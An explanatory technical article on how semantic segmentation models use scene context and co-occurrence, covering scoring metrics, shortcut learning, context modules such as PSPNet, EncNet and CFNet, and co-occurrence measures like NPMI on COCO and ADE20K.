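# Co-occurrence in scene-parsing datasets and the reliance of segmentation models on context

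## What segmentation models do, and when using context becomes a shortcut

Semantic segmentation, also called scene parsing, is the computer vision task of assigning every pixel of an image a class, such as road, sidewalk or car. *Semantic Image Segmentation* (Csurka, Volpi and Chidlovskii, 2023), a survey of two decades of work, lists driver assistance, robot navigation and medical image analysis among the task's uses. The models learn from photographs whose contents people have outlined and named by hand. In these photographs, some things regularly appear together, such as cars on roads and pillows on beds. A model can learn these regularities along with what the objects look like, and this often helps it. Context becomes a problem when an object's surroundings count for more than the object itself, but defining that point exactly requires first explaining what the models compute.

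### From an image to labelled pixels

A segmentation model takes as input a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. For every pixel, it computes one score per class, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and outputs the class with the highest probability. ADE20K, a widely used dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes, has 150 classes in its standard version, so a model for it computes 150 scores per pixel.

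Each training photograph is paired with a mask, a second grid that holds the right class for each pixel. Annotators make masks by drawing polygons around regions and naming them. Csurka and colleagues put this at an hour or more per image before semi-automatic tools cut the time. Labelling consistently is also hard. *Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2016) reports that the expert who labelled all of ADE20K, which has class pairs as close as mountain and hill, still had a pixel error rate of 17.6 percent.

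The usual training loss is pixel-wise cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class, averaged over pixels. If the model gives a sidewalk pixel a 0.9 probability of being sidewalk, the loss for that pixel is about 0.11. If the probability is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average. The loss depends only on the probability given to the correct class, regardless of which part of the image the evidence came from.

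To score a trained model, researchers mostly use intersection over union (IoU). For one class, this is the number of pixels the model rightly gives to the class, divided by the number that belong to the class in the mask, in the prediction or in both. Take a tiny image of 100 pixels:

| True class | Predicted road | Predicted sidewalk | Predicted car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 58 | 2 | 0 | 60 |
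| Sidewalk | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Car | 2 | 0 | 18 | 20 |

The mask has 20 sidewalk pixels, the prediction has 12, and they overlap on 10, so the union is 20 + 12 − 10 = 22 and the IoU is 10/22, or 0.45. The IoU is 58/72, or 0.81, for road and 18/20, or 0.90, for car. The mean over the three classes (mIoU) is 0.72. Plain pixel accuracy would be 0.86, which makes the loss of half the sidewalk look minor.

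Published scores normally pool the counts over a whole test set. *Growing to See* (2026), a paper on training vision models, follows the common procedure for ADE20K, which is to add up each class's intersections and unions over all 2,000 validation images, divide total intersection by total union, and average over the 150 classes. Pooling can hide poor results on unusual scenes. Suppose sidewalks have the same size union in every image, and a model scores 0.80 on the 95 percent of images with ordinary surroundings and 0.40 on the rest. Its pooled score is 0.78. Csurka and colleagues note more generally that a dataset-wide score cannot distinguish a model that does moderately well on every image from one that does very well on some and very badly on others.

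*Panoptic Segmentation* (Kirillov, He and colleagues, 2018) divides classes into *things*, which are countable objects such as people, animals and tools, and *stuff*, which is amorphous material such as grass, sky or road. Semantic segmentation ignores this difference, so two parked cars that touch become one region of car. But the difference matters for context, because much of the context is stuff. *COCO-Stuff* (2016) added 91 stuff classes to the 80 thing classes of COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and argued that stuff helps in recognising small or uncommon things.

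### Kinds of context, and how a network takes them in

Context is everything in the image outside the object that the model is labelling. One kind is the other objects present, as when a monitor makes a keyboard likely. Another is position, both in the frame and relative to other things. In Zhao and colleagues' example, an airplane is likely to be on a runway or in the sky, not over a road. A third is the type of scene, such as a bedroom, street or airport terminal, which changes how likely every class is. These kinds overlap, since a monitor is also a sign of an office.

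Older systems handled these cues in separate components. Csurka and colleagues describe some that used a whole-image classifier to rule out unlikely classes, and others that explicitly modelled the spatial relations between classes. A modern network encodes all of this in the same learned weights, so nobody can tell just by inspecting them how much a given label depends on the object and how much on its surroundings.

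In a convolutional network, the standard design of the 2010s, each unit computes its value from a small window of the layer below, often three positions by three. A unit therefore depends on a 5×5 patch of the image after two such layers and a 7×7 patch after three. If a layer keeps only every second position, each later layer widens the patch by twice as much. This patch is the unit's *receptive field*, and nothing outside it can affect the unit. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) gives receptive fields of 212 pixels on a side for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for the deeper ResNet-101, the last of which is wider than many input images.

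Those are upper limits. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much an output changes when a single input pixel changes slightly, and found that influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve. Their network for street scenes had a theoretical field of 505×505 pixels. The zone with appreciable influence was about 100 pixels across before training and about 150 after, when it covered about 7 percent of the theoretical area. This growth suggests that the network learned to use more of the surroundings, although learning to cover large objects would have the same effect.

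Zhao and colleagues built PSPNet, the pyramid scene parsing network, to correct this short reach. Their module averages the network's features over the whole image and over the cells of 2×2, 3×3 and 6×6 grids. It then enlarges these averages to full size and attaches them to the local features at every position, so each pixel's label can depend on a summary of the entire scene. On ADE20K, the mIoU of their ResNet-50 model rose from 37.2 to 41.7 percent; averaging over the whole image alone brought it to 40.1. The gain is large for a small change, but the module also adds some trainable layers, so context may not account for all of it.

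Transformers, which have since displaced convolutional networks in much of this work, can draw on the whole image from the first layer on, as Csurka and colleagues note. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called self-attention updates each patch with a weighted sum over all the patches, using weights computed from the patches themselves. Some versions, such as the Swin Transformer, restrict attention to local windows to save computation. *Glass Segmentation with Fusion of Learned and General Visual Features* (2026) describes Swin and the current practice of joining a general-purpose pretrained transformer to a segmentation decoder.

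The designers widened the view deliberately and with good reason. Road and sidewalk can have the same local texture, as Csurka and colleagues point out, so a small window of grey paving is not enough to tell which of the two it shows. But a network with access to the whole image does not necessarily depend on it, and might use the surroundings only where local detail is not enough.

### Shortcut learning

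A *spurious cue* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, so it may not predict the label in other data. Shortcut learning is learning to rely on such a cue. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. The standard example comes from image classification, where the model gives one label to a whole picture. A classifier that has learned to recognize cows from pictures of them in pastures fails to recognize a cow on a beach.

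Geirhos and colleagues use a toy experiment to show how a shortcut arises. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when shape and location were no longer linked, because it had learned to classify by location. Classifying by shape and classifying by location fit the training images equally well. Both rules also fit ordinary test images, because randomly splitting one collection puts the same regularities in the training and test sets. Distinguishing the rules requires images in which the cue no longer matches the label. Testing for reliance on context therefore means comparing usual-context cases, where object and surroundings go together as in most training images,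 with unusual-context cases, where they do not.

A common explanation for why a network would prefer the places is *simplicity bias*. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) describes how networks tend to adopt easy features that reduce the loss, such as colour, texture or background, ahead of evidence that is harder to learn. Architecture also matters. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from taking the location shortcut in their toy example. By the same reasoning, a network that attaches a summary of the whole scene to every pixel can use scene-type shortcuts that a network with a narrow view cannot.

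### Use and over-reliance

Context is still a legitimate cue, and a model can make mistakes by using too little of it. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier network that labelled a boat on a river as a car because it relied on appearance. Cars are seldom on rivers, so a model that took the river into account would have avoided the mistake.

An example with invented numbers shows how to use context correctly. If appearance and surroundings are independent evidence once the class is fixed, their odds multiply. Suppose the appearance of the blurred shape on the river favours car over boat by 2 to 1, but boats outnumber cars by 50 to 1 among objects surrounded by water. This 50 to 1 is the *contextual prior*, the odds before anyone looks at the object itself. The combined odds are 25 to 1 for boat. Now suppose a car is standing in a flooded street, close to the camera and in good light, and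 its appearance favours car by 1,000 to 1. The contextual prior is still 50 to 1 for boat, so the combined odds are 20 to 1 for car. A model that set the prior at 5,000 to 1 instead would call the car a boat.

A segmentation model uses context legitimately when context helps it label a patch that the object's own pixels leave ambiguous, but it over-relies on context when context outweighs clear evidence from the object. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) set a similar standard, that a model should use contextual cues when they are available and still recognise objects that appear without them.

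Researchers can't directly read how much weight a trained network gives to context, so they have to infer over-reliance from its behaviour, typically from a label that changes when the surroundings change and the object does not. A single mistake in an unusual scene is weak evidence, since a model that weighs context and appearance correctly will still sometimes mislabel a distant, blurry object. A model may also have the right prior for its training photographs but be used where that prior is wrong, such as in a city that floods every spring. Some dependence on neighbouring objects is reasonable even when it causes an error. Shetty and colleagues found that a model often relabelled a plant pot as a trash can after they erased the plant, and they considered this harmless because an empty pot looks like a trash can.

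Over-reliance on context produces two errors, which the same authors illustrate with a desk. If the desk has a keyboard but no monitor, the model may miss the keyboard because the two usually appear together. If it has a monitor but no keyboard, the model may report a keyboard anyway. In a segmentation, a missed object's pixels are assigned to another class, and a falsely reported object takes pixels from the correct class. Both errors lower the keyboard's pooled IoU, the first by shrinking the intersection and the second by enlarging the union. Per-image scoring can penalize the second error less. Csurka and colleagues describe a variant that averages only over the classes in each image's mask. Under that variant, labeling road as sidewalk in an image without sidewalks lowers only the score for road.

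### Whether a label for every pixel protects against shortcuts

Segmentation should arguably suffer less from context shortcuts than classification. A classifier is trained on one label per picture and can use any part of the picture to predict it. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) lists classes in ImageNet, the standard classification dataset, for which the background still triggered the label nearly every time after the researchers had covered the object. Military uniforms, for instance, seemed to trigger the label for bearskin, the tall fur hat, though the covering patch may also have affected the results. Training would penalize a segmentation model for a rule as crude as "grass means cow", because the model would label the grass as cow and get every grass pixel wrong.

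A model can still learn a subtler shortcut that fits the pixel labels. If every cow in a training set stands on grass and every dog lies on a sofa, a model could find an animal's outline from its fur and shape, name the animal from its surroundings, and match every label. The masks mark where the animal ends but don't specify which evidence should decide what it is. In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) observed errors of this form, in which the boundaries around an animal were largely correct but the label named the wrong animal. They also cite earlier work on medical images in which segmentation models exploited padding and annotation marks that have no anatomical meaning.

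The large number of labels also provides less evidence about context than it seems to. A cow that fills 50,000 pixels supplies 50,000 labels, but they all come from one cow in one field, so they amount to a single example for judging whether a cow has to be on grass.

Models seem even more likely to rely on context when labelling surfaces than when labelling objects. A cow has a head and legs, but a stretch of paving may offer only a texture that it shares with the road beside it, so a model has to use other parts of the image to identify it. Shetty and colleagues call segmentation a "more local and strongly supervised task" than classification, but the model they tested often labelled sidewalks differently after they erased a car from the image.

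## Accuracy studies: what the scene-context literature found

Vision researchers built context into scene parsing because it raised accuracy. They usually test this by comparing a model's score with and without contextual information. In the early models, context was a separate term in a formula, so a reader can work out exactly when it outweighs an object's appearance.

### Rescoring regions by the objects around them

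*Objects in Context* (Rabinovich, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2007) starts from five relations between an object and its setting, proposed by the psychologist Biederman and colleagues: objects block the view of what is behind them, rest on surfaces, have a familiar size, have a usual position, and occur in some settings but not others. Computer vision researchers had given little attention to the last of these. Rabinovich and colleagues added it as a correction step that could follow any recognition system. Their example is a tennis match in which a system has recognised the court, player and racket but labelled the ball a lemon.

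The system first divides the picture into segments and classifies each one separately by its patterns of small patches. This gives every segment Sᵢ a probability p(cᵢ | Sᵢ) of belonging to class cᵢ. A conditional random field (CRF), a model that scores all the labels in a picture jointly, then chooses the combination with the lowest energy:

E(c₁, …, cₖ) = − Σᵢ log p(cᵢ | Sᵢ) − Σᵢ,ⱼ φ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

In the paper, the model is a probability, and this energy is its negative logarithm with a constant left out. The first sum is the appearance term, which is low when each label suits the segment's own pixels. The second is the co-occurrence term. Each pair of classes has a number φ, which is high if the two often appear in the same image, and a high φ lowers the energy. This second sum covers every pair of segments, however far apart they are. To set φ, the researchers counted how often each pair of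 classes shared a training image, then adjusted φ until a simple model of which classes appear together fitted those counts.

To illustrate the trade-off between context and appearance with invented numbers, suppose that φ is 1 between tennis ball and each of court, player and racket, and 0 between lemon and all three. If we count each pair once, the context term is 3 higher for ball than for lemon. If appearance gives lemon a probability of 0.6 and ball 0.3, the appearance term is log 2, or about 0.69, higher for lemon, so the label changes from lemon to ball. A real lemon on the court would keep its label only if appearance made lemon more than e³, or about 20, times as probable as ball.

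Rabinovich and colleagues tested the method on two photo collections, MSRC and PASCAL. They also tried a second source for φ, a web tool called Google Sets that listed items related to a word. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | No context | Google Sets | Training counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSRC | 45.0 | 58.1 | 68.4 |
| PASCAL | 61.8 | 63.4 | 74.2 |

The training counts did much better than Google Sets, which the researchers attributed to Google Sets linking too few pairs of classes. The training counts may also have had an advantage because they reflect which classes tend to appear together in the same collection the test images came from. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

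The gains are also net figures, because the context term changed some correct labels to wrong ones. In one test image, it relabelled a building among trees, grass and sky as an aeroplane. Rabinovich and colleagues attributed most such mistakes to weak appearance evidence, since their patch descriptor ignored colour, and expected richer descriptors to remove many of them. The energy function supports this, because a fixed φ is less likely to change a label when p(cᵢ | Sᵢ) is more confident. But the benefit depends on φ staying fixed, which is not guaranteed in a network that learns appearance and context together.

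### Counts from web text and priors for position

Co-occurrence counts need not come from images. Bengio, Dean and colleagues (2013), in *Using Web Co-occurrence Statistics for Improving Image Categorization*, took them from a few billion web documents. They counted how often two object names fell within the same 20 consecutive words, and kept the pairs that did so more often than chance would give. Their best-performing method chooses a final score α for each class by minimising

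− μᵀα − λ αᵀSα + ε αᵀα

where μ holds the scores of an image classifier and S holds the web counts, rescaled. The first term rewards agreement with the classifier, the second rewards high scores for classes that go together, and the third keeps the scores from growing too large.

Web counts raised the share of correct labels among the top five from 50.6 to 53.1 percent on SUN12, a set of scenes with 3,765 classes. Counts from the training images raised it only to 50.8 percent, perhaps because the set has only about ten training examples per object. None of these differences was statistically significant, since the test set had just 798 images. The gain on ImageNet was significant and larger, from 24.8 to 34.8 percent for the top label. But most ImageNet pictures have only one label, so part of that gain may come from pooling the scores of related classes rather than from using one object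 to recognise another.

Bengio and colleagues also warned that one variant of their method, which penalised differences between the scores of classes that often occur together, could create "hallucination" artifacts when only one of the two was in the image. For example, a model might wrongly predict a keyboard because the image contains a monitor. The variant they preferred also raises the score of a class when another class that often occurs with it scores highly, so it carries some of the same risk.

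Neither of these methods uses position, although sky is usually at the top of a picture and road at the bottom. *Spatially Constrained Location Prior for Scene Parsing* (Zhang, Verma and colleagues, 2016) divides each image into a 6×6 grid and estimates the probability of finding each class in each block, given each class in every other block. With eight classes, this gives 80,640 probabilities. To label a new image, the system classifies each small patch by appearance, adds up the evidence from labels elsewhere in the grid and in adjoining patches, and combines the results using weights learned for each class.

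On the Stanford Background dataset of outdoor scenes, this raised pixel accuracy from 43.1 to 81.2 percent. On SIFT Flow, a larger outdoor set with 33 classes, accuracy rose from 63.4 to 87.0 percent. The gains are large, but they start from a weak appearance classifier, which labelled fewer than half the pixels correctly on Stanford Background's eight classes. The method also favoured common classes. It labelled 91 percent of sky pixels correctly but only 37 percent of mountain pixels, and mislabelled a quarter of the mountain pixels as tree.

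A later version computed the prior separately for each test image, using only the training images most similar to it. In *Non-parametric spatially constrained local prior for scene parsing on real-world data*, Zhang (2020) reports that ten similar images were enough to exceed 80 percent pixel accuracy on SIFT Flow, and that the benefit levelled off at about 100 images. If ten training images supply most of the useful context for a test image, the dataset contains few surprising scenes.

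Some deep networks also use position priors. *Cars Can't Fly up in the Sky* (2020) describes an add-on module for driving scenes that uses a pixel's height in the frame. The cameras in driving datasets sit on the front of a car, so the mix of classes changes strongly from the top of the image to the bottom. This pattern depends partly on the camera's position, so it may be less reliable on a steep hill or from a drone.

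### How the value of context depends on the image

In *Exploring Tiny Images*, Parikh, Zitnick and Chen measured how much context helps recognition when the object itself is easy or hard to see. They used MSRC photographs at 32 and about 320 pixels on the longer side. Eleven people and a CRF assigned one of 21 classes to an outlined segment, given the segment alone, the rest of the picture with the segment blanked out, or the whole picture. The CRF resembled that of Rabinovich and colleagues, with added terms for segment location and size. The table gives accuracy in percent.

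| Image and recogniser | Segment alone | Whole picture |
|---|---|---|
| High resolution, people | 96 | 98 |
| High resolution, machine | 86 | 89 |
| Low resolution, people | 66 | 89 |
| Low resolution, machine | 65 | 78 |

Context added 2 or 3 points for both people and the machine at high resolution, but 23 points for people and 13 for the machine at low resolution. The high-resolution scores had less room to rise, so the share of errors that context removed is a fairer comparison. That share rose from about a fifth at high resolution to over a third at low resolution for the machine, and from a half to about two thirds for people. The difference between resolutions is smaller by this measure, but context still helped more at low resolution. The machine's context model was identical at both resolutions, so context became more useful only because the appearance evidence became poorer, as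 should happen with a legitimate cue.

At low resolution, people who saw only the surroundings were right 67 percent of the time, about as often as those who saw only the object. That figure may be too high, because the visible outline of the blanked segment sometimes revealed its shape.

Parikh and colleagues also calculated how accurate a system could be on MSRC without using any of the object's pixels. Guessing evenly among the 21 classes gives about 5 percent, guessing by class frequency gives 14 percent, and guessing the most likely class for each location gives 30 percent. A model can therefore score above chance on a dataset by guessing from context, without having learned what anything looks like.

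How much context helps varies with the dataset. In Corel, a set of 100 wildlife pictures with seven classes, the only prominent pairings were polar bears with snow and rhinos or hippos with water. Co-occurrence helped there, but relative location and size did not. Parikh and colleagues concluded that models need large and varied data to learn the structure of the world rather than the peculiarities of a dataset.

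One of their examples shows that a helpful correction can depend on luck. The appearance model labelled a car on a road as a cat. Cats seldom appeared with roads, trees and sky in the training images, so the co-occurrence term changed the label to building. The region was too small for a building, so the size term then correctly changed the label to car. The same steps would have relabelled a real cat on the road as a car if its appearance had been equally uncertain.

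### PASCAL-Context and the modest gains of existing models

PASCAL, a standard benchmark for object recognition, was poorly suited to studying context. Parikh and colleagues noted that its photographs were realistic, but about half had only one labelled object and 55 percent of pixels had no label. In *The Role of Context for Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation in the Wild*, Mottaghi, Chen and colleagues (2014) filled this gap by labelling every pixel of the 10,103 training and validation images in PASCAL VOC 2010. The resulting dataset, PASCAL-Context, has 540 categories, though researchers usually test on the 59 most frequent.

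With these labels, Mottaghi and colleagues found that existing context models brought "rather modest" improvements. This finding concerns object detection (drawing a box around each object), not segmentation. They then built a detector that uses the classes above, below, left and right of a candidate object, as well as those present anywhere in the image. It reached a mean average precision of 30.8 (higher is better), compared with 26.7 and 27.8 for two earlier context models. How a model represents context therefore affects its accuracy, even on the same images.

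Mottaghi and colleagues compared two existing segmentation methods. SuperParsing finds similar training images and transfers their labels, while O2P classifies regions by their own features. They later corrected the published results because of a bug in the evaluation code and inaccuracies in the original annotations. The corrections were large. O2P's corrected IoU for cats is 36.7 percent, while a summary of the original work gave 53.5. Over the 33 classes on which O2P did best, its corrected average IoU is 29.1 percent and SuperParsing's is 15.2. On the other 26 classes, O2P averages 4.8 percent, with 0.5 for sidewalk.

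Mottaghi and colleagues attributed SuperParsing's poor results to the variety of PASCAL images. SuperParsing borrows labels from similar scenes, which works best when a test image has close matches in the training set, as seems common in SIFT Flow. O2P's scores also show that recognising the regions themselves was still a major problem in 2014, one that better use of context could not have solved alone.

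### Learned context in deep networks

Deep networks improved how models used both appearance and context at the same time. The corrected O2P figures give an mIoU of about 18 percent over all 59 classes. In Zhang's comparison, FCN-8s, an early fully convolutional network (one that labels every position in an image), reached 39.1 percent. It had no special module for scene context, so much of the improvement probably came from better learned features.

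Researchers then added modules to give models more information about the scene. PSPNet's module, which averages features across the scene, raised mIoU on ADE20K by about 4.5 points. Zhao and colleagues raised PSPNet's score by only 2.1 points when they deepened the underlying network from 50 to 269 layers.

Zhang, Dana and colleagues (2018), in *Context Encoding for Semantic Segmentation*, made the contextual prior more explicit. Their network, EncNet, works in four steps:

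1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each describing one location.
2. The context module compares every vector with 32 learned reference vectors and adds up the differences over all locations, giving more weight to the closest references. The result is a summary of the image that keeps no record of where anything was.
3. From this summary, the module computes a number between 0 and 1 for each feature channel (one entry of the feature vectors).
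4. It multiplies the channel by that number at every location, and a final layer labels the pixels.

The researchers give the example of turning down the evidence for vehicles in an indoor scene. To make the summary informative, they added a second training loss, which requires the network to predict from the summary which classes are present anywhere in the image. This loss counts small and large objects equally. The network can still recognize an unusual object after the multiplication, since strong evidence can survive scaling and the object itself contributes to the summary. But the multiplication applies to the whole image, so a wrong summary can weaken correct evidence everywhere.

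On PASCAL-Context, the baseline with a 50-layer ResNet scored 41.0 percent mIoU. Adding the context module raised this to 47.6 percent, and adding the extra loss raised it to 49.2 percent. Together they required about 3 to 5 percent more computation. A 101-layer version reached 51.7 percent.

*Co-occurrent Features in Semantic Segmentation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a later paper by the same first author, reports 46.3 percent for a baseline of the same kind and depth, nearly as high as EncNet's score with its context module. The later baseline had improved pretraining and an additional training loss, and the researchers averaged its predictions over several image sizes. Some of the apparent benefit of context can therefore disappear when the comparison model is better.

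Their new model, CFNet, computes context separately for each location. It measures how similar the location's features are to those at every other location, after a learned transformation, and converts the similarities into weights that add up to one:

p(x_c | x_t) = exp(s(x_c, x_t)) / Σᵢ exp(s(xᵢ, x_t))

Here x_t is the feature at the location to be labelled, x_c is a feature elsewhere, and s is their similarity. The weights are used as in self-attention, except that a summary of the scene also adjusts them, because a person is likely to appear with chairs indoors and vehicles outdoors. Together with a whole-image average, the module raised the baseline's score from 46.3 to 51.6 percent. Adding EncNet's module raised it by only another 0.8 points, which suggests that the two modules capture much of the same information. The 101-layer version scored 54.0 percent with background counted as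 a sixtieth class, a record at the time. Zhang's retrieval method later reported 58.7 percent on the 59 classes, but that is surprisingly high for a classifier with 16 hidden units and would need replication.

CFNet's main example is a stretch of water that could be a river or the sea. The image also shows a boat, and the researchers argue that boats typically appear with the sea. Yet in Zhao and colleagues' example, the boat that an earlier network mistook for a car was on a river. The association between boats and the sea holds only when the photographs in a dataset support it. As a precaution, the CFNet researchers dropped some co-occurring features at random during training so that the network could cope without them. Ordinary benchmark scores can't show whether this worked, because most benchmark images contain the objects that usually appear together.

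Some later work returned to explicit co-occurrence. Liu, Schonfeld and Tang, in *Exploit Visual Dependency Relations for Semantic Segmentation*, counted how often regions of two classes touch in the training masks and used the counts to set how strongly each class's features influence another's. Their network also multiplies the features of each class by its estimated probability of being in the image. This suppresses false predictions of absent objects, but it would also suppress a real object if the network gave it a low probability in that scene. Liu and colleagues describe such relations as prior knowledge about the real world that helps a model generalise. The counts come from training annotations, so the relations directly describe only the dataset, and they help elsewhere only as far as the dataset resembles the world.

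### What a gain in accuracy can show

All these studies train and test on images with similar co-occurrence patterns. Parikh and colleagues split their images at random and kept the class distributions consistent across the splits. The training and test images of PASCAL-Context likewise come from one collection. A gain from adding context therefore shows that context carries information about the labels, but not that the model would still label images accurately if the context were missing or misleading.

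A hypothetical test set of 1,000 objects shows how much these can differ. In it, 200 objects are blurred. Appearance is enough to identify every clear object but only half the blurred ones. Context suggests the right class for all but 20 objects, which are in unusual surroundings. Four of those 20 are blurred.

| Model | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Correct among the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance only | 90.0% | 18 |
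| Context for blurred objects only | 99.6% | 16 |
| Context for every object | 98.0% | 0 |

Both models that use context beat appearance alone by at least 8 points, and a paper could fairly report either as a success. But the last model does not use the objects at all, and it fails every time the surroundings are unusual. The middle model does slightly worse than appearance alone on the 20 unusual cases, a reasonable tradeoff for its large gain on the rest.

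The studies of explicit models come closer to separating these cases. With a CRF, a researcher can switch off the co-occurrence term, leave the appearance term untouched, and see which labels change. Rabinovich and colleagues used this comparison to find the building that was relabelled as an aeroplane. In the deep-network studies, the baseline is usually a second network, trained from the start without the context module. This network may have learned to extract more from appearance because it had less context, so its score doesn't show how the full network would perform if its usual context disappeared. To measure that, researchers have to keep the trained network fixed and change the images, for example by erasing an object and checking whether the labels around it change.

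## What co-occurrence counts contain, and what they predict

Researchers who erase a car from a street scene need some expectation of how a good model would segment the altered image, and the training data can provide one. If two classes often appear in the same images, each is evidence for the other, and counting those images gives a first estimate of how strong the evidence is. Many studies of context use ADE20K, COCO or COCO-Stuff, which differ in how their makers collected the images and what the annotators labelled.

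### ADE20K, COCO and COCO-Stuff

ADE20K has 20,210 images for training, 2,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, chose them from three older collections to cover 900 types of scene. One expert annotator outlined the contents of every image and added class names as new objects appeared, which produced 2,693 classes of object and stuff. Most of these are rare. The standard version uses the 150 classes that cover the most pixels, 35 of them stuff and 115 of them objects. The average image contains 10.5 classes, so most objects appear alongside many other labelled classes.

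COCO is larger, with 328,000 images, but has fewer classes. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) chose 91 everyday objects that a four-year-old would recognise, and released masks for 80 of them. They took the photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site used mostly by amateurs. They wanted objects in natural surroundings, but searching for "dog" mainly returned large, centred dogs, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car", or for an object together with a type of scene. Crowd workers then removed the remaining posed pictures. The average COCO image contains 3.5 of the classes, and only 10 percent of images contain just one, compared with more than 60 percent in ImageNet and PASCAL.

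COCO's original masks cover only things, so a researcher could use them to count how often a snowboard appears with a person, but not how often it appears on snow. *COCO-Stuff* added masks for stuff, such as snow and grass, to 164,000 COCO images. Its annotators brushed a class over small regions that a program had marked out, which took about three minutes per image. Stuff covers 69 percent of the labelled pixels.

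### Two ways to measure co-occurrence

The simplest measure is the conditional share, which Shetty and colleagues computed for every pair of COCO classes:

share of a's images that contain b = count(a and b) / count(a)

In an invented dataset of 1,000 images, a skateboard appears in 20, a person in 450, and both in 19. A person appears in 19/20, or 0.95, of the skateboard images, but a skateboard appears in only 19/450, or about 0.04, of the person images. The share depends on which object we start from because people appear in many scenes that don't involve skateboarding.

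A high share does not necessarily mean that two classes have a special connection. People appear in 45 percent of these images, so a class with no connection to people at all would still have a share of about 0.45. Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two classes appear together with how often they would do so by chance. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, use it to compare common and rare classes on one scale:

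NPMI(a, b) = log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ] / −log p(a, b)

Here p(a) and p(b) are the fractions of images that contain each class, and p(a, b) is the fraction that contain both. The score is 0 if the classes are independent and 1 if they appear in exactly the same images. It approaches −1 as the number of shared images goes to zero. For skateboard and person, p(a, b) is 0.019. If the two were independent, it would be 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.009, so they appear together 2.1 times as often as expected by chance. The logarithm of 2.1 is about 0.75 and −log 0.019 is about 3.96, so the NPMI is 0.75 / 3.96, or about 0.19.

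That is a low score for a pair with a share of 0.95. Even if every skateboard came with a person, it would only rise to 0.20. Compare a second invented pair from the same 1,000 images:

| | Skateboard (a) and person (b) | Toaster (a) and microwave (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a | 20 | 20 |
| Images with b | 450 | 30 |
| Images with both | 19 | 15 |
| Share of a's images with b | 0.95 | 0.75 |
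| Share of b's images with a | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| NPMI | 0.19 | 0.77 |

A microwave is much better evidence for a toaster than a person is for a skateboard. Seeing a microwave raises the probability of a toaster from 2 to 50 percent, while seeing a person raises the probability of a skateboard only from 2 to 4 percent. But when no person is present, the probability of a skateboard falls to 0.2 percent (one of 550 images), about 23 times lower than in images with people. NPMI is low for person and skateboard because it measures only how much the two classes overlap beyond chance. A researcher who used NPMI alone to choose which objects to erase could overlook an important dependence.

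Gairola and colleagues computed NPMI for the 80 COCO classes from 117,266 training images. The pair "toaster and microwave" scored high, "toaster and car" scored low, and toasters and giraffes never appeared together. One or two photographs can change a rare class's scores considerably, so Gairola and colleagues accepted a pair as typical only if it appeared in at least five images.

### Measured values

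Shetty and colleagues found that at least 90 percent of COCO images with a skateboard, surfboard, tennis racket or handbag also contain a person. Many classes share more than 60 percent of their images with some other class. Co-occurrence is close to symmetric within some groups, such as mouse, keyboard and monitor, or spoon, fork and cup. They also measured road and sidewalk segmentation on 407 ADE20K images, of which 258 (63 percent) contained a car.

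Achara and colleagues measured how strongly an animal co-occurs with a type of scene. They took COCO images with cats or dogs but not both, and added up the area covered by COCO-Stuff classes they had listed as indoor or outdoor. They classified an image as indoor or outdoor if one kind covered clearly more area than the other.

| Images with | Indoors | Outdoors | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats only | 71% | 5% | 24% |
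| Dogs only | 5% | 88% | 7% |

In a manual check of 200 of these scene labels, 99 percent of the unambiguous ones were right. With unclear images excluded, a rule that called every indoor animal a cat and every outdoor animal a dog would be right about 94 percent of the time.

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, though. Achara and colleagues used 592 images of outdoor cats in their experiments. If these were 5 percent of the cat images, COCO would have about 12,000 cat images, or a tenth of all its publicly labeled images, which seems too many. The same problem arises with indoor dogs. The direction of the pattern is believable, but the exact shares may be wrong.

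### What the counts omit, and who shaped them

Image-level counts record only whether two classes appear in the same image. A distant car that fills 30 pixels counts as much as a traffic jam, and a person holding a tennis racket counts as much as a person standing across the court from the racket.

Co-occurrence counts also leave out position. Zhou and colleagues labelled each position in the frame with the class that most often occupies it in ADE20K, which gave sky at the top, then wall, building and floor. This single map matched 20.9 percent of the pixels in the average image. *COCO-Stuff* measured relative position by recording which classes surround each region, at what distance and in what direction. Cars usually appear above road, trains above railway track, and snowboards surrounded by snow. The most predictable neighbours were usually above or below the region rather than to its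 left or right, probably because things rest on surfaces.

The same analysis gave each class an entropy, a measure of how uncertain its neighbours are. Snowboards and aeroplanes had some of the lowest values, and people had one of the highest. Averaged over classes, the entropy was 3.22 for COCO-Stuff, 2.42 for PASCAL-Context, 2.18 for ADE20K and 1.20 for SIFT Flow. These averages are not strictly comparable, because more classes allow more uncertainty. But ADE20K scored below PASCAL-Context even though it has more than twice as many classes in use, which suggests that its scenes are more predictable.

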